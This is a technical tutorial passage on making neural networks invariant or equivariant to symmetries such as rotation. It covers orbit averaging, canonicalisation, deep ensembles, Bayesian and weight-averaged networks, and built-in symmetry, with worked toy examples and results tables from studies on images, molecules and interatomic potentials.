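An invariance penalty on training outputs does not guarantee invariance on inputs unlike the training data. Lyle and colleagues found that plain augmentation can also do badly on such inputs. They trained perceptrons on digits in all four orientations and measured how much the predictions varied when an image was rotated. During training, this variation fell on digits but rose on pictures of clothes. It also differed more across random seeds on clothes than on digits, which suggests that the networks' random starting weights still affected their predictions on clothes.

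Two procedures can make a network's output invariant on every input without tying its weights. One transforms each input to the trained network, and the other averages the outputs of many networks trained from different random initial weights.

### Averaging one network's outputs

Orbit averaging needs no retraining. It averages a network's outputs over all four 90-degree rotations of an image, which makes the result exactly invariant to those rotations, for images of clothes as well as digits.

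If the loss is convex, the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses, so averaging the outputs also can't raise the average loss over the orbit. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the logits. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 in one position and trails by 2 in another. The losses are 0.02 and 2.13, which average 1.07. Averaging the logits first gives a lead of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

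Averaging can still lower accuracy. If the correct class leads by 1 in three positions and trails by 5 in the fourth, its average margin is −0.5, so a network that was right in three of the four positions is wrong in all four after averaging.

Lyle and colleagues conclude that averaging is better than augmentation, which is better than doing nothing, and they recommend averaging at test time even for networks trained with augmentation. Besides the convexity argument, they prove a tighter upper limit on the error of averaged models. They acknowledge that a tighter upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself is lower.

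Averaging over transformations requires one forward pass (one run of the network) for each transformation. Four passes are practical in most uses. But an image of 36 by 36 pixels has 1,296 cyclic shifts, or 5,184 combinations of shifts and quarter-turns, and ten points can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. If any angle is allowed, there are infinitely many rotations.

For large groups, one can average over k randomly chosen transformations. If each input gets a fresh random choice, the typical distance between the outputs for x and gx shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Averaging over ten random rotations instead of one cuts that distance to about a third, and the logit error, which is a squared distance, to a tenth. Using the same evenly spaced angles every time gives exact invariance to rotations by multiples of the spacing, apart from interpolation error, but doesn't guarantee invariance to other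 rotations.

Averaging during training is riskier. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on rotated images of clothes, averaging over a few random rotations at each step. The loss fell for the averaged output but rose for the network without averaging, so such a network has to keep using averaging after training. When they averaged over all four quarter-turns instead, the training loss was lower but the network overfitted.

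### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation replaces the repeated passes with a single pass by first turning every input to a standard pose. The rule could be to turn an image until its largest value comes first. The four-pixel image (5, 0, 0, 1) then stays unchanged, and its turned copy (1, 5, 0, 0) becomes (5, 0, 0, 1). The network receives the same image in both cases, so it gives the same output.

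The weak point is the choice of pose, because a barely visible change to the image can alter it. The image (5, 0, 4.9, 1) is already in its standard pose. Brightening its third pixel by 0.2 gives (5, 0, 5.1, 1), which the rule turns into (5.1, 1, 5, 0). The network's input is now upside down, and a network that isn't invariant may well change its answer.

Exact ties can break the invariance. The image (5, 0, 5, 1) and its half-turn (5, 1, 5, 0) both start with a 5, so a rule that leaves such images unchanged passes two different images to the network. Averaging the outputs for the two tied poses would fix this but require a second pass, and the output could still change abruptly when an image comes close to a tie.

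Kaba and co-authors proposed in 2023 using a second network to determine the pose. For exact invariance, its output must change in step with the input, so that the image always ends up in the same position. The second network must therefore be equivariant, which training an ordinary network to estimate pose does not guarantee.

### Averaging over random starts

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of networks that share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. People usually build one to improve accuracy or estimate uncertainty. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that training on augmented data can also make the ensemble invariant, even though its members are not.

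The earlier linear model with four inputs shows how this is possible. Training drives w₁ and w₂ to 1 but never changes w₃ and w₄. A network that starts with w₃ = 0.3 and w₄ = −0.5 gives 3.3 for the new input (1, 2, 1, 0) and 2.5 for its swapped copy (2, 1, 0, 1). One that starts with −0.2 and 0.6 gives 2.8 and 3.6. If the starting values of w₃ and w₄ have a mean of zero, the output averaged over all random starts is x₁ + x₂, which is 3 for both inputs.

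This is compatible with what Moskalev and colleagues found, because they tested single networks. They averaged the networks' errors over four seeds, not the networks' outputs.

### Why the mean is invariant

Gerken and Kessel's proof concerns infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent on the squared error. As Perin and Deny's theory also assumed, training such a network amounts to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Averaged over random starts, the output after training for time t is

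f̄_t(x) = Θ(x, X) A_t Y, where A_t = Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηtΘ(X, X))).

Here X is the list of training images, Y is the list of their labels, and η is the learning rate. Θ(x, X) is the list of similarities between x and the training images, and Θ(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training images. For a perceptron that should ignore rotation, the proof has three steps.

1. Rotating both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so Θ(gx, gx′) = Θ(x, x′). The kernel of the first layer is the dot product of the inputs, which rotation preserves, and each later layer's kernel depends only on the kernels before it. It follows that Θ(gx, x′) = Θ(x, g⁻¹x′).
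2. With full augmentation, the training set contains every turned copy of every image, so turning the entire set only reorders it. The similarities of gx to the training images are therefore those of x in a different order. In symbols, Θ(gx, X) = Θ(x, X)Π, where the matrix Π does the reordering.
3. By step 1, applying Π before or after Θ(X, X) gives the same result, and the same is true of A_t. Π also leaves Y unchanged, because all copies of an image have the same label. Hence f̄_t(gx) = Θ(x, X)ΠA_tY = Θ(x, X)A_tΠY = f̄_t(x).

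For example, suppose the training set holds image A with label 1, image B with label −1, and a half-turned copy of each. A new image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 to the two copies of A, and 0.3 and 0.2 to the two copies of B. Giving the new image a half turn swaps the two similarities in each pair. At the start of training, the mean output grows in proportion to the sum of similarity times label, which is 0.2 whether or not the new image is turned.

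The proof never requires the new image to resemble the training images, or training to have finished. (Before training the guarantee is empty, since the mean output is zero for every input.)

A single network, by contrast, computes

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) A_t (Y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is its random starting function. Training corrects f₀ on the training images but can leave much of it in place elsewhere, and f₀ generally differs between x and gx. Averaging over starts removes f₀, just as it removed w₃ and w₄.

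Perin and Deny showed that a fixed kernel can fail badly on a pose missing from one class. Their result is consistent with this proof, because step 2 requires that rotating the training set only reorder it. When a pose is missing, rotation also changes which images the set contains.

Gerken and Kessel extend the proof to equivariant outputs and to convolutional and graph networks.

### Networks of finite width

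Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) therefore analyzed how the weights evolve instead of using the kernel.

In the four-input model, swapping the inputs has the same effect on the output as swapping w₁ with w₂ and w₃ with w₄. More generally, transforming the input of a suitable network is equivalent to transforming its weights. With full augmentation, a set of weights and its transformed version have the same loss. Two networks that start as transformed versions of each other therefore stay that way throughout training.

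Suppose one network ends with weights (1, 1, 0.3, −0.5) and its twin ends with the last two swapped, (1, 1, −0.5, 0.3). They give 3.3 and 2.5 on the new input, and 2.5 and 3.3 on the swapped copy, so their mean is 2.9 on both. If every set of starting weights is as likely as its transformed version, the mean of an infinite ensemble is also the same on an input and its transformed copy.

The theorem needs two main conditions:

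- The starting weights must have a symmetric distribution. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance satisfy this for common architectures.
- The architecture must allow the transformed version of every set of weights that it allows. A square filter satisfies this for quarter-turns, but a filter confined to a lopsided patch of pixels doesn't.

The first condition is easy to break in the four-input model. If the initial weights had a mean of 0.4 for w₃ and 0 for w₄, an ensemble of any size would give 3.4 for the new input and 3 for its swapped copy. The functions between layers must also respect the transformation, as functions that treat every pixel alike do.

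Under these conditions, the result holds at any width and any training time. It also covers stochastic gradient descent with randomly drawn transformations, which is how people usually train. It applies to continuous groups too, as long as the transformations act exactly on the inputs. Rotations by arbitrary angles on a pixel grid don't meet this requirement.

Running a network's twin on x gives the same output as running the original network on the swapped copy of x, so the mean of an infinite ensemble equals the mean of its orbit-averaged members. If the group is small, orbit averaging makes one trained network exactly invariant with a few forward passes per input, while an ensemble needs many training runs to come close. The ensemble makes more sense for someone who wants one for other reasons, or whose group is too large to average over for every input.

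### Experiments on unfamiliar inputs

Gerken and Kessel used the Ising model for their first test. In this model of magnetism, each cell of a grid holds +1 or −1, and the energy depends on which neighbours agree. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees leaves the energy unchanged. They trained ensembles of 100 to 10,000 perceptrons on 128 five-by-five grids in all four orientations. To make unfamiliar inputs, they filled the cells with random numbers with a standard deviation of 20.

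On these, a single network's predictions varied over the four turns by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. Averaging independent random errors reduces them by the square root of their number, so a hundredfold reduction would require averaging 10,000 such errors. Averaging 100 networks would leave about 8%.

In a second experiment, Gerken and Kessel trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, with the clothing images rotated to 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced angles. They then tested the networks on handwritten digits and counted how many rotated copies of each image received the same label as the unrotated original. The table converts their counts to percentages and leaves out the original, which matches by definition.

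| Method | 4 angles (%) | 8 angles (%) | 16 angles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, one network | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| Augmentation, ensemble | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| Built-in symmetry | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Standard pose chosen by a second network | 100 | 92 | 76 |

All four methods had roughly the same total number of parameters. The ensemble's size is unclear, because Gerken and Kessel give 100 networks in the caption to these results and ten in their description of the comparison. The ensemble's small lead over built-in symmetry at 16 angles is well within the variation they report. The two exact methods fall below 100% at 8 and 16 angles because of interpolation. Canonicalisation is affected most, because it rotates the image a second time.

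The third experiment used microscope images of human colorectal tissue in nine classes. Gerken and Kessel wanted unfamiliar images that didn't all receive the same label, so they adjusted random images until the untrained ensemble assigned them confidently to different classes. Even ensembles of five networks gave more consistent labels under rotation than their individual members did, and the effect was larger with twenty.

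Nordenfors and Flinth trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on MNIST with random quarter-turns, then tested the ensemble on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. To test their second condition, they repeated the experiment with filters that used only some corners of a three-by-three square. In one version, they set the weights at the used corners to zero at the start, which made the starting weights symmetric but not the architecture.

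| Filters | Starting weights | Same label, digits (%) | Same label, photographs (%) | Typical KL divergence, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Symmetric | 99 | 96 | 0.03 |
| Lopsided | Symmetric | 99 | 94 | 0.11 |
| Lopsided | Lopsided | 97 | 89 | 0.51 |

The theorem would suggest this ranking, though even the lopsided ensembles were surprisingly close to invariant. Nordenfors and Flinth suspect this is because only the corners broke the symmetry. The gap grew with five-by-five filters, which left more room for asymmetry. The ensemble with lopsided starting weights also became more invariant during training, so augmentation may make an ensemble more symmetric even when the starting condition fails, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

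Most of these scores count matching labels, so an ensemble that gave every digit the same wrong label would score 100%. Averaging can also make the output less sensitive to input changes in general. In the four-input model, the mean doesn't depend on x₃ or x₄, so it is 3 whether x₃ is 1 or 100. A divisor like the one in the latent G-EED would correct for this loss of sensitivity.

The mean can also be wrong. If the true rule in the four-input model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, the new input and its swapped copy should both give 4, but the ensemble gives 3 for both. Adding more members won't correct this, because the training data contains no information about inputs 3 and 4.

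### Too few members or transformations

Gerken and Kessel calculate how many members are enough. If the members' outputs for an input have variance Σ, their mean lies within δ of the infinite ensemble's output with probability at least 1 − p when the number of members exceeds

(2Σ/δ²) ln(1/(√π p)).

With a variance of 1, about 485 networks keep the mean within 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 48,500 keep it within 0.01. Members' predictions differ more on unfamiliar inputs, so an ensemble large enough for the test set may be too small for the inputs where the guarantee matters most. When Nordenfors and Flinth cut their ensembles to ten members, they became considerably less invariant, especially on the photographs. With 100 members, invariance was still quite good on digits.

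Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the error caused by incomplete augmentation. Suppose the four-input model trains only on (2, 1, 0, 0), with label 3. Averaged over random starts, w₁ ends at 1.2 and w₂ at 0.6, so the ensemble gives 3 for the training input but 2.4 for its swapped copy, (1, 2, 0, 0).

Augmenting a fixed training set can cover only some of the transformations in a continuous group. Gerken and Kessel prove that the invariance error of an infinitely wide ensemble is then at most εC(x), where C(x) doesn't depend on the rotation and ε is the largest distance between any rotation and the nearest one used in training. The distance between two rotations is the most that their results can differ on an input of length 1. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) extends this bound to equivariant outputs by adding a similar distance for the transformations of the output.

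For points in a plane, 16 evenly spaced angles give an ε of about 0.2. The bound is much weaker for images. If an image shows a wheel with 16 dark and 16 light spokes, turning it by 11.25 degrees, halfway between two training angles, swaps dark and light everywhere, so ε is 2, its largest possible value. Most images change far less. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, after training with 16 angles, the predicted label stayed the same for over 90% of randomly chosen rotations.

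### Replacing the ensemble with one training run

In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) replace the ensemble with a Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution over weights. After one training run, they can draw as many sets of weights as needed from this distribution and average the outputs. If the distribution starts out symmetric, it stays symmetric under mild conditions when training uses full augmentation and penalizes departures from a prior with the same symmetry. The mean output is then exactly invariant, and the extra error from drawing only T sets of weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

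Stochastic weight averaging takes less computation to use because it averages the weights from late in a single training run into one network, which needs only one forward pass. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, report that it improved equivariance on five image datasets and a molecular task. Their theory, which assumes very wide and well-trained networks, predicts a larger gain in equivariance than better performance alone would bring.

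The two methods give different results for weights that the training data doesn't affect. In the four-input model, w₃ and w₄ don't change during ordinary training, so averaging the weights over time leaves them at 0.3 and −0.5, and the model still outputs 3.3 and 2.5 for the two inputs. In the Bayesian version, the penalty returns both weights to their prior distribution. If that distribution has a mean of zero, the average output is 3 for both inputs.

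## When to build the symmetry into the architecture

Averaging makes an unconstrained network invariant, but it requires extra forward passes or training runs. A designer who knows the symmetry can tie the weights instead. The statistical argument for tying them starts from a lemma by Elesedy and Zaidi, which gives the exact error that a lack of invariance adds.

Suppose that each label is Y = f*(X) plus noise with mean zero, that the true function f* is invariant, and that the group leaves the distribution of inputs X unchanged. Then for squared error,

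E‖Y − f(X)‖² − E‖Y − Qf(X)‖² = E‖f(X) − Qf(X)‖².

The left side is how much the expected error falls when the orbit average Qf replaces f. The right side is the mean squared size of the remainder f − Qf. They are equal because f* and Qf are constant on each orbit and the remainder averages to zero there, so the cross term vanishes.

The four-input model from earlier gave 3.3 for a new input and 2.5 for its swapped copy. If the correct answer is 3, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The orbit average, 2.9, has a squared error of only 0.01. Averaging lowers the error by 0.16, the square of each output's distance from the average (0.4). If the correct answer is 4, averaging also lowers the error by 0.16, from 1.37 to 1.21, but most of the error remains.

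The lemma holds for any distribution that the group leaves unchanged, so it can apply to shifted inputs too. But the size of the remainder differs between distributions, and training makes it small only on the inputs that training covers. In the four-input model, the remainder was zero on every training input. Tying may therefore remove much more error under shift than it did on the test set, but the lemma doesn't limit the error that is left.

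Averaging a network's outputs over rotations can make it less accurate if some orientations are missing from the inputs. Suppose a network correctly outputs 3 for an upright image but outputs 2 for the same image on its side. If all inputs are upright, averaging the two outputs changes a correct answer to 2.5.

*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) splits the augmentation loss in a similar way. With squared error, the average loss over rotated copies equals the error of the averaged output plus the variance of the output across rotations. Augmentation therefore indirectly penalises differences between the outputs for rotated copies.

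For other losses the split is approximate, and the variance is weighted by the curvature of the loss. With two classes and cross-entropy, that curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. It falls from 0.25 when the two classes are predicted to be equally likely to about 0.00005 when one logit exceeds the other by 10. In regression, the weight on the variance does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

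### How much data a symmetry saves

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate how large the gain is. With n examples, d independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, and noise of variance σ², the expected gain from averaging an ordinary least-squares fit is

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1), for n > d + 1,

where dim A is the number of independent linear functions whose orbit average is zero. For quarter-turns of a 1,296-pixel image, dim A is 1,296 − 324 = 972. The gain is 1.38σ² with 2,000 examples, 0.11σ² with 10,000 and 0.01σ² with 100,000. Real images aren't independent Gaussian pixels, but the formula shows how more data can replace a built-in symmetry on familiar inputs.

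Augmentation can capture the statistical benefit without covering the entire group. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, study classical regression and density estimation with a function space of dimension r, in which the invariant functions form a subspace of dimension r_inv. With a random set of about r/r_inv transformations, estimates improve with more data at the same rate as with the full group. For linear functions of ten numbers that may come in any order, r is 10 and r_inv is 1, so about ten random orders would be enough, up to a constant factor, instead of all 3,628,800. They also prove that exact invariance requires the entire group if the function space is rich enough. A few random transformations can therefore give good average accuracy without guaranteeing that the model is exactly invariant.

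A symmetry group with |G| members is usually predicted to cut the number of examples a tied network needs by a factor of |G|. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested this on points scattered over a flat ring. The labels alternated around the ring in a pattern that repeated n times, so it was exactly symmetric under rotations by 360/n degrees. Every network had 1,185 parameters. Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

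| Group order n | Averaging over the correct angles | No constraint | Averaging over wrong angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | Not reached with 6,400 |

For orders 1 and 2, all the networks needed the same number of examples.

If the prediction holds, each doubling of n should double the saving, giving a slope of 1 on a log–log plot. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05 that ignores variation between training runs. A smaller replication gave a mean slope of 0.54, with an interval that accounts for this variation and runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so it includes zero. A third run, with more finely spaced training sizes, gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval too wide to support a conclusion.

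Adly calls the study exploratory, partly because he chose the estimator after seeing the data. The counts in the table suggest a large saving on this task, but they don't establish its rate.

### Imposing the wrong symmetry

The wrong-angle networks used rotations 0.7 times the correct size. From order 3 upwards, in the cases where they reached the target, they needed at least four times as many examples as networks with no constraint. Adly regards this as his most secure finding. But the interval he cites for it, 0.79 to 3.26, compares the wrong angles with the correct ones. His interval for the wrong angles against no constraint includes zero, so the evidence of harm comes mainly from the raw counts.

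Cancellation between rotated copies may explain the harm from the wrong angles. For order 3, the network has to produce a wave with three peaks around the ring, but it averages over rotations of 0, 84 and 168 degrees. Each step shifts the wave by 0.7 of its period, so the copies largely cancel and only 13% of the amplitude remains. For the other orders from 4 to 12, between 10% and 18% remains. For order 2, where the wrong angles did no measurable harm, 59% remains.

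These networks could still learn because their angles didn't form a group, so averaging weakened the pattern without erasing it. Exact invariance to a wrong group can be much worse. On the three-peak task, every orbit under quarter-turns contains two points of each class, so a network invariant to quarter-turns could do no better than chance. Wang and colleagues calculate this kind of minimum error.

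Adly also reports that an augmented network failed to reach the target at every order of 3 or more. This result is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, because he computed the training loss from the average of the logits over all n rotations and then tested the network on single inputs. If four copies of an example have logits of 9, 7, 1 and −5, the average is 3 and the loss is low, yet the network misclassifies the fourth copy. Ordinary augmentation computes a loss for each copy, so it would penalise that mistake.

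When Adly restored the averaging at test time, the results matched those of the tied network exactly, because the two networks then perform the same calculation.

### Reasons to leave the symmetry out

An approximate symmetry may still be worth imposing. Write r* = f* − Qf* for the part of the true function that breaks the symmetry, and r = f − Qf for the corresponding part of the network. The calculation behind the lemma then gives a gain from averaging of

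E‖r* − r‖² − E‖r*‖².

Averaging the outputs for an input and its transformed copy helps if the network's estimate of the difference between them is worse than assuming no difference. Suppose the correct answers are 3.1 and 2.9, and the network outputs 3.3 and 2.5. Averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.02, even though the symmetry is only approximate. With enough data, the network would learn the difference between 3.1 and 2.9, and averaging would then increase the error. The walking recordings of Elhag and colleagues seem to be such a case.

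Augmentation offers more room for compromise because the designer can limit the size of the transformations. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) derive a trade-off in choosing that size. Larger transformations make the trained model depend less on individual examples but move the training data further from the original distribution.

The amount of computation required also affects the choice. Adly points out that averaging over n rotations takes n passes per example, so even if it cuts the data needed by a factor of n, total training computation stays about the same. This is worthwhile when each label requires an expensive experiment, but not when data is plentiful. More elaborate equivariant layers can require more computation. Nowara and colleagues report that an equivariant network with 0.5 million parameters took 90 minutes per pass through the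 data, while an ordinary convolutional network with 111 million took two hours.

The best-known system to leave the symmetry out is AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. According to *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), its developers found that the architecture didn't need invariance or equivariance to rotating or shifting the whole molecule, and they left out both for simplicity. This is strong evidence that a very accurate model can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but it doesn't show how closely the model's predictions rotate with its input.

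### Molecule generation

Nowara and colleagues measured both quality and symmetry. Their networks generated new molecules from a known one, the seed, by repeatedly adding and removing noise. If the method is equivariant, rotating the seed should rotate the results without changing which molecules appear or how often. They checked whether the generated molecules were chemically stable and how many were distinct.

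| Network | Parameters (millions) | Stable, unrotated seeds (%) | Stable, rotated seeds (%) | Distinct, rotated seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 0.5 | 41 | 41 | 95 |
| Convolutional, augmented | 111 | 72 | 71 | 57 |
| Convolutional, augmented | 28 | 67 | 64 | 81 |
| Convolutional, augmented | 7 | 53 | 49 | 92 |
| Convolutional, not augmented | 111 | 66 | 61 | 83 |

The largest augmented network produced the highest percentage of stable molecules, and rotating the seed barely changed that percentage. But the network also generated many more duplicates. It had over 200 times as many parameters as the equivariant network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of symmetry from that of size.

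The gap between rotated and unrotated seeds grew from one point to four as the augmented networks shrank, but the standard deviations were 16 to 29 points, so the trend is only suggestive. Equal percentages also don't prove equivariance, because two different sets of molecules can be equally stable.

Removing noise once was much easier to learn. Even with 1% of the training data, about 11,000 molecules, the outputs for rotated inputs differed by less than the network's ordinary reconstruction error. However, rotated copies of a molecule had clearly different features inside the large augmented network. Nowara and colleagues conclude that the network stored redundant versions of the same molecule, which may be why it needed so many parameters. Moskalev and colleagues found similar differences between the features of rotated digits in a far smaller network.

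### Does more scale remove the advantage?

In 2024, Brehmer and co-authors compared ordinary and equivariant transformers on simulated rigid-body interactions. The ordinary networks matched the equivariant ones in data efficiency when trained with augmentation and enough passes through the data, but the equivariant networks did better at every computing budget tested. In 2025, Vadgama and co-authors reported that equivariance helped more as tasks on three-dimensional point clouds became more complex, even when a task didn't strictly require it.

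*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that the advantage of equivariant architectures grows with scale. Researchers often find that a model's error falls as a power of the computation used to train it. In this paper, the power depends on the architecture, and error falls faster for the more strongly equivariant ones. For example, if one model's error falls as C^(−0.2) and another's as C^(−0.3), where C is the amount of computation, a thousandfold increase in C divides the first error by about 4 and the second by about 8.

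*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* cautions that a model whose error falls faster as data grows doesn't necessarily have the lower error, so an equivariant model may still be less accurate on a small dataset. The tutorial also cites work suggesting that, contrary to the scaling result, exact symmetry can hinder improvement as data grows. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing architectures that differ in much more than their symmetry.

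### Accuracy and symmetry in interatomic potentials

The most detailed recent evidence concerns interatomic potentials, which calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Rotating the arrangement should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a 730-million-parameter model with no built-in rotational symmetry.

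One estimate of how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry assumes that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (Å), a hundred-thousandth of a micrometre. An atom 4 Å from the centre can rotate to any point on a sphere with an area of about 200 square Å. Dividing this area into patches 0.1 Å wide, with one copy for each patch, gives about 20,000 copies.

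| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifts of a crystal with a 10 Å repeating cell | About 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | About 3 × 10³² |

These are rough estimates, but they explain why nearly all modern potentials still build in symmetry under shifts and reorderings. "Unconstrained" potentials here are those that don't build in rotational symmetry and sometimes don't enforce energy conservation either. Whether to build in a symmetry depends on how hard it is to learn.

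On a benchmark for finding stable crystals, PET had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.924, against 0.925 for the best equivariant model in the comparison. PET's results used averaging over a grid of rotations, though this significantly affected only the positions of the atoms. PET also needed more passes through the training data than published equivariant models.

Bigi and colleagues then used PET without averaging to relax 256,963 crystals, moving the atoms until the forces nearly vanished. At a tolerance of 0.01 Å, 70% of the crystals kept their original symmetry, and at 0.1 Å, 88% did. With a version that predicted forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, only 16% kept it at the stricter tolerance. Averaging raised that to 77%.

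Losing symmetry during a relaxation can be the right outcome. In these calculations, titanium atoms in a body-centred cubic arrangement are at an unstable equilibrium. An exactly equivariant model predicts zero force on every atom there, so the relaxation leaves the structure unchanged. PET's small symmetry errors tipped the structure into a more stable one. Users of an equivariant model can get the same result by randomly nudging the atoms before starting.

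*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tested 64 pretrained potentials, all with reported errors close to those of quantum-mechanical calculations. Models with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the rotation test, while PET and two other model families without this constraint scored close to 0.

These scores exaggerate the contrast because they are calculated as exp(−d/λ), where d is the measured error and λ is 0.001 for symmetry tests. An error of 0.001 scores 0.37, and an error of 0.01 scores 0.00005. A score near 0 therefore means that the error isn't tiny, but it could be 1% or 50%. Together, the scores and the relaxation results mean that models with equal benchmark accuracy can differ greatly in symmetry, and that this difference matters in some uses but not others.

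An architecture guarantees only the symmetries its designer chose, and only if the implementation is correct. In the same tests, the model DPA-4-Pro scored above 0.98 on rotations but 0.04 on mirror symmetry, which its architecture doesn't enforce. Another model, M3GNet, should have given the same energy however the user described a crystal's repeating cell, but it scored 0.29. Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect a fault in the code that lists each atom's neighbours.

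### Learning which weights to share

A middle course is to let training determine how the weights are tied. In 2024, van der Linden and co-authors proposed a network that stores one set of weights and learns matrices that rearrange it into further copies. Each matrix has non-negative entries, and every row and column sums to 1.

For the toy filter (2, 1, 0, −1), a matrix that moves every weight one place along gives the exact quarter-turned filter, (−1, 2, 1, 0). A matrix halfway between this one and the identity gives (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5), the average of the original and turned filters. If training drives the matrix entries to 0 or 1 in a pattern that matches the group, the network becomes an ordinary tied network. If the data supports only part of the symmetry, the entries can stay between 0 and 1.

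A learned pattern has the advantage of applying to every input, including classes the network never saw rotated. But the data must contain enough evidence for the network to learn the pattern, and an almost correct matrix does not guarantee exact symmetry.

### Checks before choosing

The task often determines whether the symmetry is exact. The energy of an isolated molecule can't depend on its orientation, whereas a walking person's movements depend on which way is down. If the labelled data naturally contains many orientations, one can train a free network without augmentation and compare its held-out error with that of its orbit average. A higher error for the average suggests that the symmetry is wrong or only approximate. If the data contains only one orientation, this test can't be used, and the decision has to be based on knowledge of the subject.

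The choice also depends on the inputs the network will receive in use. Augmentation is a good choice for familiar objects that may appear in any orientation. If the symmetry is exact, weight tying (or, for a small symmetry group, exact averaging over the group) is a better choice for new kinds of object, or for classes whose training data lacks some poses.

The right measurement depends on what happens to the output.

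| Use of the output | What to measure | Inputs to measure it on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a label | Share of images whose label changes anywhere on the orbit | Recent unlabelled images from actual use |
| Acting on a probability | KL divergence, with its largest values as well as its mean | The same images, grouped by confidence |
| Feeding features to another model | Spread within orbits divided by the distance between different inputs | Inputs that the second model will receive |
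| Predicting forces | Size of f(gx) − g f(x) relative to typical forces | New materials and distorted structures |
| Running a long simulation | Drift or lost symmetry at the end of the run | Structures with a known symmetry |

Rare classes and missing poses need separate measurements. The same tests are also useful on a tied network. Its error should be close to rounding error for transformations that the grid represents exactly, so a larger error suggests aliasing or a bug.
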